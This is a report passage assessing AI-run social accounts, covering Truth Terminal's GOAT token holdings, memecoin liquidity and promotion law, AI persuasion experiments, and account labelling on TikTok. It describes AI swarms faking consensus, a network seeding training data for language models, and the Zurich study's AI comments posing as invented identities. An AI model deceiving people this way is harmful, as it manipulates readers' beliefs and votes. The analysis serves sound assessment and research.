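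### How Truth Terminal came to hold tokens

The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an X account set up by Andy Ayrey, a website consultant from New Zealand. In March 2024 Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a site where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model talk to each other endlessly. Their conversations produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture from the early web, and Ayrey wrote a paper about it with Claude's help. He then trained a version of Llama, Meta's open model, on the paper and the strangest conversations. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the X account's launch to 17 June 2024.

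The first large sum came three weeks later. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, asked the account about its plans. The account posted a wish list and a bitcoin address, and he sent $50,000 in bitcoin. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes him describing the money as an unconditional personal research grant to both the account and Ayrey. A text the model wrote shortly afterwards, reproduced by the Daily Dot, gives the account's following as 8,500.

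According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, the account proposed its own token before any existed, which only people who had engaged with the account could buy, and users began "farming" interactions with it. Part of the audience was therefore there for a token, and those followers may well leave once there is nothing to buy.

*Truth Terminal*, an online reconstruction, gives a timeline of the night of 10 October. At 10.11 p.m. the account posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. At 11.17 p.m. an X user linked the account to a new token of that name, GOAT, which an anonymous person had made on the memecoin site pump.fun. At 1.16 a.m. Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the token and would buy any, and twelve minutes later it posted its endorsement.

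By 15 October GOAT had a market capitalisation of about $150 million. That day another X account, known for alarming posts about AI, told the story in a viral post. DL News reports that the token had doubled in value by the evening, and some readers wrongly believed that the AI had created it. Blockworks put the market capitalisation at $450 million later that month, and the reconstruction puts it at over $1 billion.

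Truth Terminal's share of this was small. People sent it GOAT and other tokens, and Blockworks estimated that Truth Terminal's and Ayrey's wallets together held about 0.3 per cent of all GOAT, all of it received as gifts. At a market capitalisation of $450 million, that holding was worth $1.35 million on paper. Other people, including early buyers, held the rest.

### What Ayrey approved, and who holds the keys

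Reports differ on how much control Ayrey had over the posts. Blockworks says the AI wrote them and Ayrey approved them. DL News reports that he monitored the account in case it posted something racist and had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse picture. In ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey says the model wrote all the tweets itself.

He describes his role in most detail in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, where he explains that he selects among branches of the model's output, picks out the important parts and steers towards novelty. This is consistent with the claim that the model wrote every word, since he could choose between drafts without writing any of them. It is harder to reconcile with the two deletions, because someone who approves every post in advance should rarely need to remove one. Perhaps his practice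 changed over time. On the scale of autonomy, the account most likely belongs in the row where a person approves the posts, at least for part of 2024.

The GOAT endorsement is poor evidence that an agent sought money on its own initiative. Ayrey raised the subject, and he may have chosen among several answers. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf, but he was unsure whether "the agent" was the model, its ideas or the bot that posted them.

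The money is easier to trace. Ayrey confirmed that he had created the wallet that received Andreessen's bitcoin, and told followers in October 2024 that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* reports that, before any such transfer, the law treated the tokens as Ayrey's personal property. CryptoRank adds that his lawyers looked for a way to assign them to Truth Terminal without leaving him a huge tax bill based on their paper value. For example, a 30 per cent tax on a gift of tokens valued at $500,000 would be $150,000, and the recipient might still owe it after the tokens had fallen to $50,000.

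Ayrey said in a statement quoted by Coinlive that a foundation established in early 2025 holds all of Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. He described this as temporary custody until the AI could become a "sovereign, independent entity". CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% as Truth Terminal Dumps Fartcoin for Goatseus Maximus* reports that he also assembled a council of people to act as the AI's agents and advocates. A foundation can legally own the tokens, but its existence doesn't show who can move them. An assessor should look up the foundation's registration, identify its directors and ask how many must sign a transfer.

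A few agents do control their own keys. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* criticises agents such as Truth Terminal for being unable to prove their autonomy. It presents an agent called TEE_HEE, whose X password and crypto key sit inside secure hardware, a design meant to give the agent exclusive control of both. If an agent lacks such a design, an assessor should assume that a person can empty its wallet.

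### What a holder can take out

In the simplest kind of liquidity pool, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. Suppose a pool holds *Y* tokens and *X* dollars. Someone who sells *q* tokens raises the token side to *Y* + *q*, so the dollar side must fall to *XY*/(*Y* + *q*). The seller receives the difference:

money received = *X* × *q* ÷ (*Y* + *q*).

If a pool holds 100 million tokens and $1 million, the price is one cent per token. At that price, a holder's 50 million tokens are worth $500,000. Selling them all leaves the pool with 150 million tokens and about $667,000, so the holder receives about $333,000 and the price falls to 0.44 cents. A 0.3 per cent fee would reduce the holder's proceeds by roughly $670.

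The table applies the formula to sales of different sizes, each starting from the same full pool.

| Tokens sold | Value at the starting price | Money received before fees | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $9,901 | 2% |
| 10 million | $100,000 | $90,909 | 17% |
| 50 million | $500,000 | $333,333 | 56% |
| 100 million | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 75% |
| 900 million | $9,000,000 | $900,000 | 99% |

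If the token has a supply of one billion, the last row represents everyone outside the pool selling at once. The token's market capitalisation is $10 million, but those holders together could take out only $900,000. Selling in small batches brings in more only if new buyers put money into the pool between batches. Otherwise, ten sales of five million tokens bring in the same total as one sale of 50 million.

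The formula also assumes that nobody reacts to the sale. This is unrealistic when the seller is the account whose jokes gave the token its value, because anyone can watch a known wallet on the blockchain. If news of the sale gets out and other holders sell 30 million tokens first, the account's 50 million bring in $214,000 instead of $333,000. If the people who funded the pool also withdraw half of what remains in it before the account sells, the account gets $167,000. The account may also have trouble attracting gifts of tokens afterwards.

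Truth Terminal's managers seem to have understood this risk. According to IQ.wiki, in January 2025 they sold some of its Fartcoin, another memecoin, in a private deal designed to avoid disturbing the market, and used the proceeds to buy more GOAT. CoinGape reports that GOAT rose 16 per cent around the news, and Coinlive reports 31 per cent over 24 hours. The purchase and the announcement of the foundation came too close together to separate their effects. But if news of a purchase can raise the price, a sale could plausibly cause a sharp fall once it became known.

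GOAT also trades on large exchanges, where buyers post the prices they will pay, so the pool formula doesn't apply to sales there. An assessor should instead calculate from the standing offers to buy how much the whole holding would sell for. The $50,000 in bitcoin could be sold with almost no effect on the price, because the bitcoin market is so large.

### What remained in 2026

GOAT has lost nearly all its value. Sanders (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Hits 24 Hour Trading Volume of $6.26 Million*, gives a market capitalisation of $13.53 million on 5 June. The price was $0.0152 on 22 August, according to MEXC's *Goatseus Maximus Price Analysis*. With a supply of about one billion tokens, that price implies a market capitalisation of about $15 million, down more than 98 per cent from $1 billion.

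According to IQ.wiki, Truth Terminal holds 0.5 per cent of the GOAT supply, or about five million tokens. These were worth about $1.8 million on paper at the January 2025 price of 35.7 cents, and about $76,000 in August 2026. Any money from Fartcoin that was put into GOAT at the January price would have lost about 96 per cent by August 2026. These figures exclude bitcoin, other tokens and any later trades, so a current valuation requires the foundation's wallet addresses.

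High trading volume doesn't make the $76,000 safer, because volume includes every trade, even those between two wallets with the same owner. The $6.26 million of GOAT traded on one day in June was equal to 46 per cent of its market capitalisation, but the same tokens may have been traded many times.

The account gained followers while the token's price fell. Blockworks counted 113,000 followers in October 2024, and Pirate Wires' *The First AI Meme God* (2025) put the number at about 250,000 in March 2025, when GOAT was far below its peak. The remaining $76,000 works out to about 30 cents per follower, but like the figure for the AI Village's donations, this isn't a usable forecast.

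The income those followers could bring in from a new token depends on whether speculators are still buying. Francis (2026) reports in *GTA 6 Meme Coins* that a memecoin tied to the game's release reached $18 million in November 2026 and that trading on one memecoin exchange doubled for a day, but that memecoins in general remained weak. An assessor should therefore enter zero for future token gifts unless the account has recently received some and sold them for ordinary money.

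### Did the audience make the money?

There is a reasonable case that the account drove GOAT's rise. It invented the name Goatseus Maximus about an hour before the token appeared, and GOAT reached $150 million within days of the account's endorsement. The effect seemed to repeat on 21 October, when, according to *Truth Terminal*, the account briefly endorsed a token called Russell, which rose 30 per cent within hours. *Truth Terminal* concludes that an AI system can move markets.

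The Russell example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small purchase can raise a token's price a lot. In a constant-product pool, the price is proportional to the square of the dollars it holds, so a 30 per cent rise takes only about 14 per cent more dollars. If the pool holds $100,000 alongside its tokens, one follower could supply the $14,000 needed.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knowingly funded a human, and that he and Ayrey played up a story about an independent AI that traders were eager to believe. Andreessen's name helped raise the token's price, which doubled after the viral post of 15 October. That post opened with his grant and came four days after Truth Terminal's own endorsement.

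The grant's role in the creation of the token itself is less clear. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, an introduction to their podcast episode, suggest that the funding sparked the account's ambition to launch a token and eventually led to GOAT. In the reconstruction, however, the account had already included a cryptocurrency in the list of plans it gave Andreessen before he offered the money.

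An AI agent's token may need very little posting to reach a high valuation. The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches* describes a later example, Flavia, an agent launched by Trevor McFedries, co-creator of the virtual influencer Lil Miquela. Its token, FLAVIA, reached a market capitalisation of $68 million in 24 hours, although the agent had tweeted only twice. Two tweets can't have built much of an audience, so buyers were presumably betting on McFedries's reputation and on the token rising as GOAT had.

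The follower count is also weak evidence for the audience explanation. The account had 8,500 followers in July, and Blockworks counted the 113,000 after GOAT had taken off, so the token may have brought in many of them.

People sent tokens to this account because it had viewers and might mention the tokens, but the tokens' paper value of more than a million dollars probably came more from market speculation than from the audience. The $50,000 came from one wealthy reader. An operator who copied the account in late 2026 could perhaps gain a similar following, but would need another wealthy patron and another speculative boom to receive similar sums.

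A better test would start with all the tokens that people asked an account to endorse over several months. An assessor could compare those it endorsed with similar ones it ignored, measuring the money that entered each pool in the next 24 hours, excluding purchases by the account or the token's creator. Blockworks reports that hundreds of people had been promoting their own tokens to Truth Terminal, so there would have been many failures to compare with GOAT.

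### What buyers tend to get

Later buyers in a pool are at a disadvantage even when nobody cheats. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) shows mathematically that people who copy a successful trader's purchases always face a worse price, because the trader's purchase has already raised it. The same applies to followers who buy a token after an account has bought it.

Suppose an account spends $100,000 on the token in the earlier pool and then posts about it. Its followers spend another $100,000 in total. The account sells first and gets about $118,000, a profit of 18 per cent. The followers then sell and get about $82,000, so they lose the $18,000 that the account gained. Later buyers could cover the followers' losses, but would then be in the same position themselves.

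Manipulation is also common enough that any steep price chart is suspect. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) tracked memecoins for three months and identified 707 that gained more than 100 per cent. Some later suffered a pump and dump, in which promoters drive up a price and sell to latecomers, or a rug pull, in which insiders sell out or drain the liquidity pool. Of the tokens that suffered these schemes, 62.9 per cent had earlier shown artificially inflated growth. The figure was 86.67 per cent among those later delisted.

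Those percentages cover only tokens on which somebody had already used a scheme to extract profit, so they don't mean that 62.9 per cent of all 707 were fraudulent, and they don't measure an average buyer's return. They do show that a doubled price can be the first stage of a scheme, which matters if an account's operator offers a token's price as proof of the account's influence.

GOAT has been a very bad investment for most people who bought it during the publicity. Someone who invested $1,000 at a market capitalisation of $450 million and held until 22 August 2026 would have had about $34 left. Early buyers who sold near the peak did extremely well, and their stories attract new buyers.

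### The law on promoting a token

Protos argued in October 2024 that Ayrey, as the owner of the assets, had legal duties concerning truth in advertising, public disclosure and any securities he promoted. The duties concerning securities have since become harder to apply in the United States. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took the position that trading in typical memecoins does not involve securities, so federal securities law does not protect buyers. The staff described memecoins as crypto assets "inspired by internet memes, characters, current events, or trends" (quoted in *MemeChain*, 2026). A federal rule requiring paid promoters of a security to disclose their payment would therefore not normally apply to a post about GOAT.

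The staff's view doesn't bind courts, and calling a token a memecoin doesn't determine its legal status. Broadly, American courts ask whether buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from someone else's work. A token like FLAVIA, sold to fund an agent that its founder is still developing, comes closer to meeting that test than a token based on a joke does.

Other American laws still apply. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission can pursue fraud and manipulation in commodity markets, and courts have treated several cryptocurrencies as commodities. Rules against deceptive advertising may also require an account to disclose that it holds a token it praises. It is less certain how those rules apply to unrequested gifts from strangers, since the usual case involves an endorser connected to a seller, and GOAT's maker is anonymous.

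The European Union's rules are more explicit. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) gives this example of manipulation: buying a crypto asset, voicing an opinion about it in the media without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time, and then profiting from the effect. MiCA also bans insider dealing. An operator who knows that an account will endorse a token in an hour, and buys some first, could break both rules. The rules apply to tokens that trade on a platform or whose issuer has applied for them to do so, so they may not cover a memecoin that exists only in a decentralised pool. In Britain, since October 2023, anyone promoting most crypto assets to the public in the course of business has needed approval from an authorised firm, or an exemption. Breaking that rule is a criminal offence.

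In the statement reported by ChainCatcher, Ayrey said he had made no trades since the hype began because he knew too much about how the system worked for trading to be fair.

An AI system cannot be a defendant under these laws, so responsibility falls on the operator or on a body such as Ayrey's foundation. Fraud cases usually depend on what a person knew or recklessly ignored, and an operator who never reads the posts may claim to have known nothing. That defence weakens after the first endorsement, especially if the operator keeps the tokens and leaves the agent running. An assessor should ask for a dated list of the account's token posts and the operator's trades, and should leave out of any forecast income from tokens that the account promoted without disclosing that it held them.

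## Assessing political and persuasive influence

An account can affect a vote without receiving any money, so its income is a poor guide to its influence. People making claims about influence also tend not to distinguish between seeing an account, trusting it, changing a belief because of it, and acting differently because of it.

### Being seen, trusted, believed and acted on

An assessor measuring how widely an account is seen needs to know how many different people its posts reach and how often each person sees them. Total views can hide a very uneven spread. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation that ran a covert campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content.

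An assessor has to ask followers whether they trust an account. A useful question is how far they would believe it on a particular subject, compared with a named alternative such as a local newspaper. People can use a source frequently without trusting it. In Rainey Center's *Young voters get their politics from creators* (2026), a poll of 1,017 registered US voters, 35 per cent said they got news or political information from influencers, creators or podcasters very or somewhat often. The poll covered trust separately.

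Researchers need an experiment to detect whether an account changes people's beliefs. They ask people for their views, randomly assign some to see the account, and then ask everyone again, ideally more than once over several months. Without random assignment, researchers can't tell whether the account persuaded its followers or attracted people who already agreed with it.

Showing that behaviour changed also requires a comparison group and a record of what people did, such as a turnout register or a donation receipt. The 1,500 petition signatures in the opening ledger record behaviour, but some signers would have signed the same petition if they had found it elsewhere.

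An assessor who looks only for changed opinions would miss some of an account's influence, because an account can change behaviour without changing anyone's beliefs. For example, it may remind a candidate's existing supporters to vote, or harass a politician until they leave public life.

### How AI personas could fake agreement

In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues worry mainly about accounts that work together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older bot networks were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule.

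The argument about fake agreement has several steps, some better supported than others. Some of the evidence comes from a covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit.

| Step in the argument | Evidence from real platforms |
|---|---|
| One operator runs many AI personas for months | Partial: the Zurich team ran dozens, but people reviewed their comments |
| The personas join a community and get a hearing | Yes, in one Reddit forum devoted to debate |
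| They push one view in several communities and like each other's posts, so the view looks popular | Older botnets have simulated agreement; the AI version is a projection |
| People take this for the opinion of their peers and adjust their own | None for AI swarms; some laboratory evidence |
| Changed opinions lead to changed votes | None for AI swarms; the 2016 Russian campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout |

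The fourth step depends on people treating each persona as an independent witness. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is equally likely to be true or false, and each independent report of it doubles the odds that it is true. Five independent reports would raise the odds from 1:1 to 32:1 (97 per cent). If one operator wrote all five, they should count as one report and raise the odds only to 2:1 (67 per cent). A reader who can't tell that the reports share a source will be far too confident in the rumour.

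People seem to adjust to AI agents in a group, at least on minor matters. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents changed the shared conventions that groups of people settled on, though nobody had assigned the agents to mediate. The experiment used a single network structure, without the separate communities and opinion leaders of a real platform. People may also give up a convention much more easily than a political belief.

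It is unclear whether many personas would have more influence than one account that people see just as often. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), a simulation with AI agents as participants, spreading a message across several sources brought no reliable advantage at equal exposure. This is weak evidence about people, but an experiment with human participants could use the same comparison, keeping the number of posts constant and changing only the number of apparent authors.

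Schroeder and colleagues call these routes to harm "conditional claims", and they offer a reasoned warning more than a report of damage. They argue that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back human-run campaigns like the Russian one. That may be true, but cheaper posts wouldn't necessarily reach new people if the same 1 per cent of users kept seeing most of them.

The article proposes defences such as monitoring for coordinated accounts. It also notes that if AI posts flood the feeds, people and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts and verification badges to decide whom to trust. Large existing accounts would then gain influence, even if new followings lost value the way Bourdieu says academic degrees do. The article also describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network is probably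 aimed at the programs that collect training data for language models, so it could have influence through those models despite its small human audience.

### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence that AI systems can change people's minds comes from studies of conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026.

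In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best in each group could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

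| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are relative to the control group. The lead in the last row comes from a slightly different calculation, in which AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

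AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. The AI systems replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to replies of roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. An assessor therefore can't take an account's persuasiveness as a sign that its posts are true.

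In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers recruited from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on those two increases, not the total amounts given.

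Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated their attitudes, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

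### From a conversation to a feed

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Someone scrolling through a feed hasn't agreed to anything and can leave after a second. An AI-run account can't hold that person's attention for 14 minutes just by writing faster. If the invented account with 150,000 followers had one 14-minute conversation with each of them, the followers would spend a total of 35,000 hours. The AI system's time might cost little, but the followers' time is much harder to get. That may be why the AI Village's 2026 fundraiser found so few donors, even though one of its agents was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that beat the canvassers.

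A post gives an AI system less chance to use its main advantage, because a post can't answer a reader's particular objection and a 50-word post has room for only a few claims. The AI systems limited to messages of that length were no more persuasive than well-prepared humans, even though they could still reply to the other person.

An account may also have advantages over a stranger in a chat. It can reach the same people for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. They also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, so an openly artificial account may still be persuasive. Some accounts hold long exchanges in replies or direct messages, which are much closer to the experiments than ordinary posts are. An assessor should ask how many exchanges lasted at least a few turns.

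### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, team members reviewed each comment before posting it, so these accounts belong in the row of the autonomy scale where an AI drafts and a person approves.

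Forum users can award a "delta" to a commenter who has changed or significantly challenged their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. In a draft summary, the researchers claimed that the AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones.

The deltas are field evidence that AI-written comments can get people to say they have reconsidered. But people come to this forum looking for counterarguments, which makes it an easier setting for persuasion than most. The ordinary commenters were not offered cash prizes or selected for skill. A delta can also mark a small change, and nobody measured whether the change lasted or affected the person's behavior.

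The accounts had also used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may have come from sympathy for these invented people or trust in their supposed experience, rather than from the quality of the arguments.

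The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told its 3.8 million users in April 2025. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The main complaint was the lack of consent. iAfrica quotes a critic who found it ironic that the researchers "had to lie to the AI about consent".

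According to iAfrica, the university's ethics committee warned before the study that it would be exceptionally challenging and advised telling participants as much as possible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval, though the lead researcher received a warning. The university then told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The claimed persuasive advantage over humans has therefore not been peer reviewed, and an assessor shouldn't use it as a persuasion rate.

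### Following creators during an election

None of this measures what happens when someone follows an account for months. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, measured this for human creators during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged randomly chosen groups to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. One group got progressive creators who mostly covered politics, and another got progressive creators who mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally policy. A placebo group got creators who avoided politics, and a control group got no recommendations.

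A recommendation alone had only a modest effect on what people watched. The main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz on the creators' videos. They reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group.

Following either kind of progressive creator moved people's political positions about 0.1 standard deviations to the left. If positions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile. The effects on votes were less certain. Participants who followed the political creators were about three percentage points more likely than the control group to report voting for Kamala Harris, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 8 points, so the true effect could be zero.

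Compared with the placebo group, the difference was six points, but about half of that arose because the placebo group reported fewer votes for Harris than the control group did. Chmel and colleagues are cautious about this result because they found no similar effect in the House or Senate elections. They also found no significant effect on turnout in either self-reports or official voter records.

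The creators who posted mostly non-political content had a larger effect per political video, and participants rated them as more trustworthy. An account that has posted recipes for a year may therefore have more political influence than its topic suggests. Two co-authors helped run the programme that supported many of these creators, but they had no access to the study data.

Chmel and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be a lower bound, because people who choose to follow a creator probably feel a stronger connection than people who are paid to. But many ordinary followers watch far less than someone preparing for a quiz. The study also tested only human creators. Applying its results to an AI-run account means assuming that followers would trust it about as much as a human creator, which needs separate testing.

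### The dispute over small effects

Sceptics can point to very large field experiments that found little or no effect. Aggarwal et al. (2023) tested an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social-media advertising against Donald Trump among 2 million persuadable voters in the 2020 US presidential election, and found no evidence that it changed average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, though the fall was no larger than its standard error. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three more experiments in which advertisements had no detectable effect on registration.

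One reason is competition for attention. The median participant in Chmel and colleagues' study already spent 13 hours a week on the three platforms, so one more account is a small part of what they see. Even large changes to a feed may have little effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram that showed people less content from politically like-minded sources but did not make their attitudes less polarised.

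Many followers also agree with an account before they find it, so an account that attracts only supporters could have a million followers and convert almost nobody. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially relatively opposed to a position and 3.7 points among those relatively favourable to it.

The average effect over millions of people can be the wrong measure, because some votes are very close and persuading one person to switch sides changes the margin by two. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* reports that an early Facebook experiment raised turnout by around half a percentage point by showing people that their friends had voted. Many elections have had smaller margins. The paper also mentions a later study of advertisements aimed at millennial voters, which found an effect only in competitive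 districts. An account can also help a candidate by getting existing supporters to vote.

However, a close vote gives an account more influence only if its followers can vote in it. If 150,000 followers were spread evenly across 340 million Americans, a town of 20,000 people would contain about nine of them. The argument is much stronger for an account that has built its audience in one town, union or professional body. Some decisions involve even fewer people. The agent in the AISI incident, for example, needed to persuade only one software maintainer.

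An account that people have trusted for years may also influence them more than an advertisement from a stranger. Chmel and colleagues found that participants who felt connected to their creators were more persuaded, but the study lasted only a few months. The connection also wasn't randomly assigned, so people who were easier to persuade may have been quicker to form one.

The sceptics have the better case about the average account's influence in a national election. Their evidence is much less reassuring about a trusted account in a small community, because the large experiments mostly tested advertisements or changes to a feed.

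### From 150,000 followers to people persuaded

The invented account in the opening ledger ended its year with 150,000 followers. Suppose it now supports a candidate in a national election. The number of votes it gains is

followers × share who are active people × share who see the posts × share who can vote × share whose vote changes.

Multiplying the middle values in the table gives 150,000 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.005, or about 79 people. In the last column, only one rate changes at a time, and the others stay at their middle values.

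| Rate | Low | Middle | High | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers who are active people | 40% | 60% | 80% | 53 to 105 |
| Active followers who see the political posts | 10% | 25% | 50% | 32 to 158 |
| Those people who can vote in the election | 50% | 70% | 90% | 56 to 101 |
| Those voters whose vote changes, on balance | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 16 to 473 |

The ranges in the first three rows are assumptions that the operator's records could narrow. The high value in the last row comes from Chmel and colleagues' comparison with their control group. It is generous for a single account because their participants followed five creators. The middle value is similar to the turnout effects in the Facebook and Biden experiments, but those effects may not apply to a choice between candidates. The low value is a guess, and the true rate could be zero, or negative if the posts put people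 off.

The account gains three votes if every rate is at its low value and 1,620 if every rate is at its high value. Most of that 540-fold gap comes from the share whose vote changes (the last row), which alone accounts for a factor of 30.

In a local election, the share of followers who can vote may matter more. The nine followers in that town of 20,000 would almost certainly yield no extra votes. An account with 5,000 followers, all of them voters in the town, would reach 750 people at the middle rates. This would yield about four extra votes if 0.5 per cent of those reached changed their minds, and about 22 if 3 per cent did. If all 22 switched from the opposing candidate, the margin would change by about 45 votes.

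An experiment could in principle measure the dominant rate, but the numbers are discouraging. Suppose half of all voters support the candidate anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a simple comparison needs about

*n* = 3.92 ÷ *d*²

people in each group. An effect of three percentage points (*d* = 0.03) requires about 4,400 people in each group, and an effect of half a point requires about 157,000, which is more than the account's entire following. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote could cut that number by more than half, but it would still run to tens of thousands.

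An assessor can therefore rarely measure how many votes a single account changes, and a precise figure from an operator or campaign consultant deserves suspicion. It is more practical to report the whole range of estimates and focus on finding out where the active followers live, how many see a typical post and whether they trust the account. Frequent actions, such as signing a petition or attending a meeting, are also easier to test than votes because assessors can use randomly timed appeals, as they can for donations.

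## Tracing accounts to one agent or operator

The estimates of income and influence so far have treated each account separately. An operator with six accounts can reach all six audiences, so an assessor who finds only one account will undervalue the operation, and a platform that removes one may have little effect on it. Attribution requires determining whether the content is AI-made, whether an AI runs the account, and which agent and operator are behind it, and answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

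| Account | Is the content AI-made? | Does an AI run the account? | Who is the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emily Hart" | Yes | No, a person did | "Sam", a student in India |
| Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter | Yes | Yes | AI Digest |
| realscarytok, which posted fake news reports on TikTok | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| An invented account on which an agent posts old railway photographs and answers comments | Only the replies | Yes | Unknown |

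Most tools that platforms now use deal only with content. The same AI label could appear on a teenager's single experiment or on a thousand posts from one agent.

### Labels on TikTok

Stanusch and colleagues checked the labels on posts from TikTok accounts that published only AI-made content. Their table covers 25,150 posts, not the 43,798 in the study's headline.

| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
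| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Creator used TikTok's AI label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Creator mentioned AI in the description or hashtags | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok added its own label | 347 | 1.38% |
| TikTok's system recorded the post as not AI-made | 293 | 1.17% |

TikTok's system classified 347 of the posts as AI-made and 293 as not. If it made no other decisions, it was right 54 per cent of the time and left more than 97 per cent of the posts unclassified. These counts are hard to reconcile with the researchers' estimate that TikTok's detection is 95 per cent accurate.

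Only 38 of 379 creators (10 per cent) labelled all their posts, while 229 labelled some and 112 labelled none. About 78 creators labelled more than 90 per cent of their posts, so a slightly looser standard for consistent labelling would double the share to about 21 per cent. A few creators removed an AI hashtag for a day and then restored it, so an assessor who checks only once can get the wrong answer.

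An earlier audit by Stanusch and colleagues, in June 2025, found labels on about half of the AI-made posts in TikTok's search results and on three of the 13 (23 per cent) in Instagram's. Instagram didn't show the label on its website, so someone checking from a desktop computer would have missed all three.

Content Credentials are signed metadata that record how a file was made or edited. TikTok has said that it may label a video automatically when it finds them, but Stanusch and colleagues concluded in late 2025 that TikTok had not implemented the standard. Even a perfect system would identify the tool that generated a video, not the person or agent who posted it. An assessor can treat a label as fair evidence that a post is AI-made but should infer nothing from a missing one.

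### What operators must disclose

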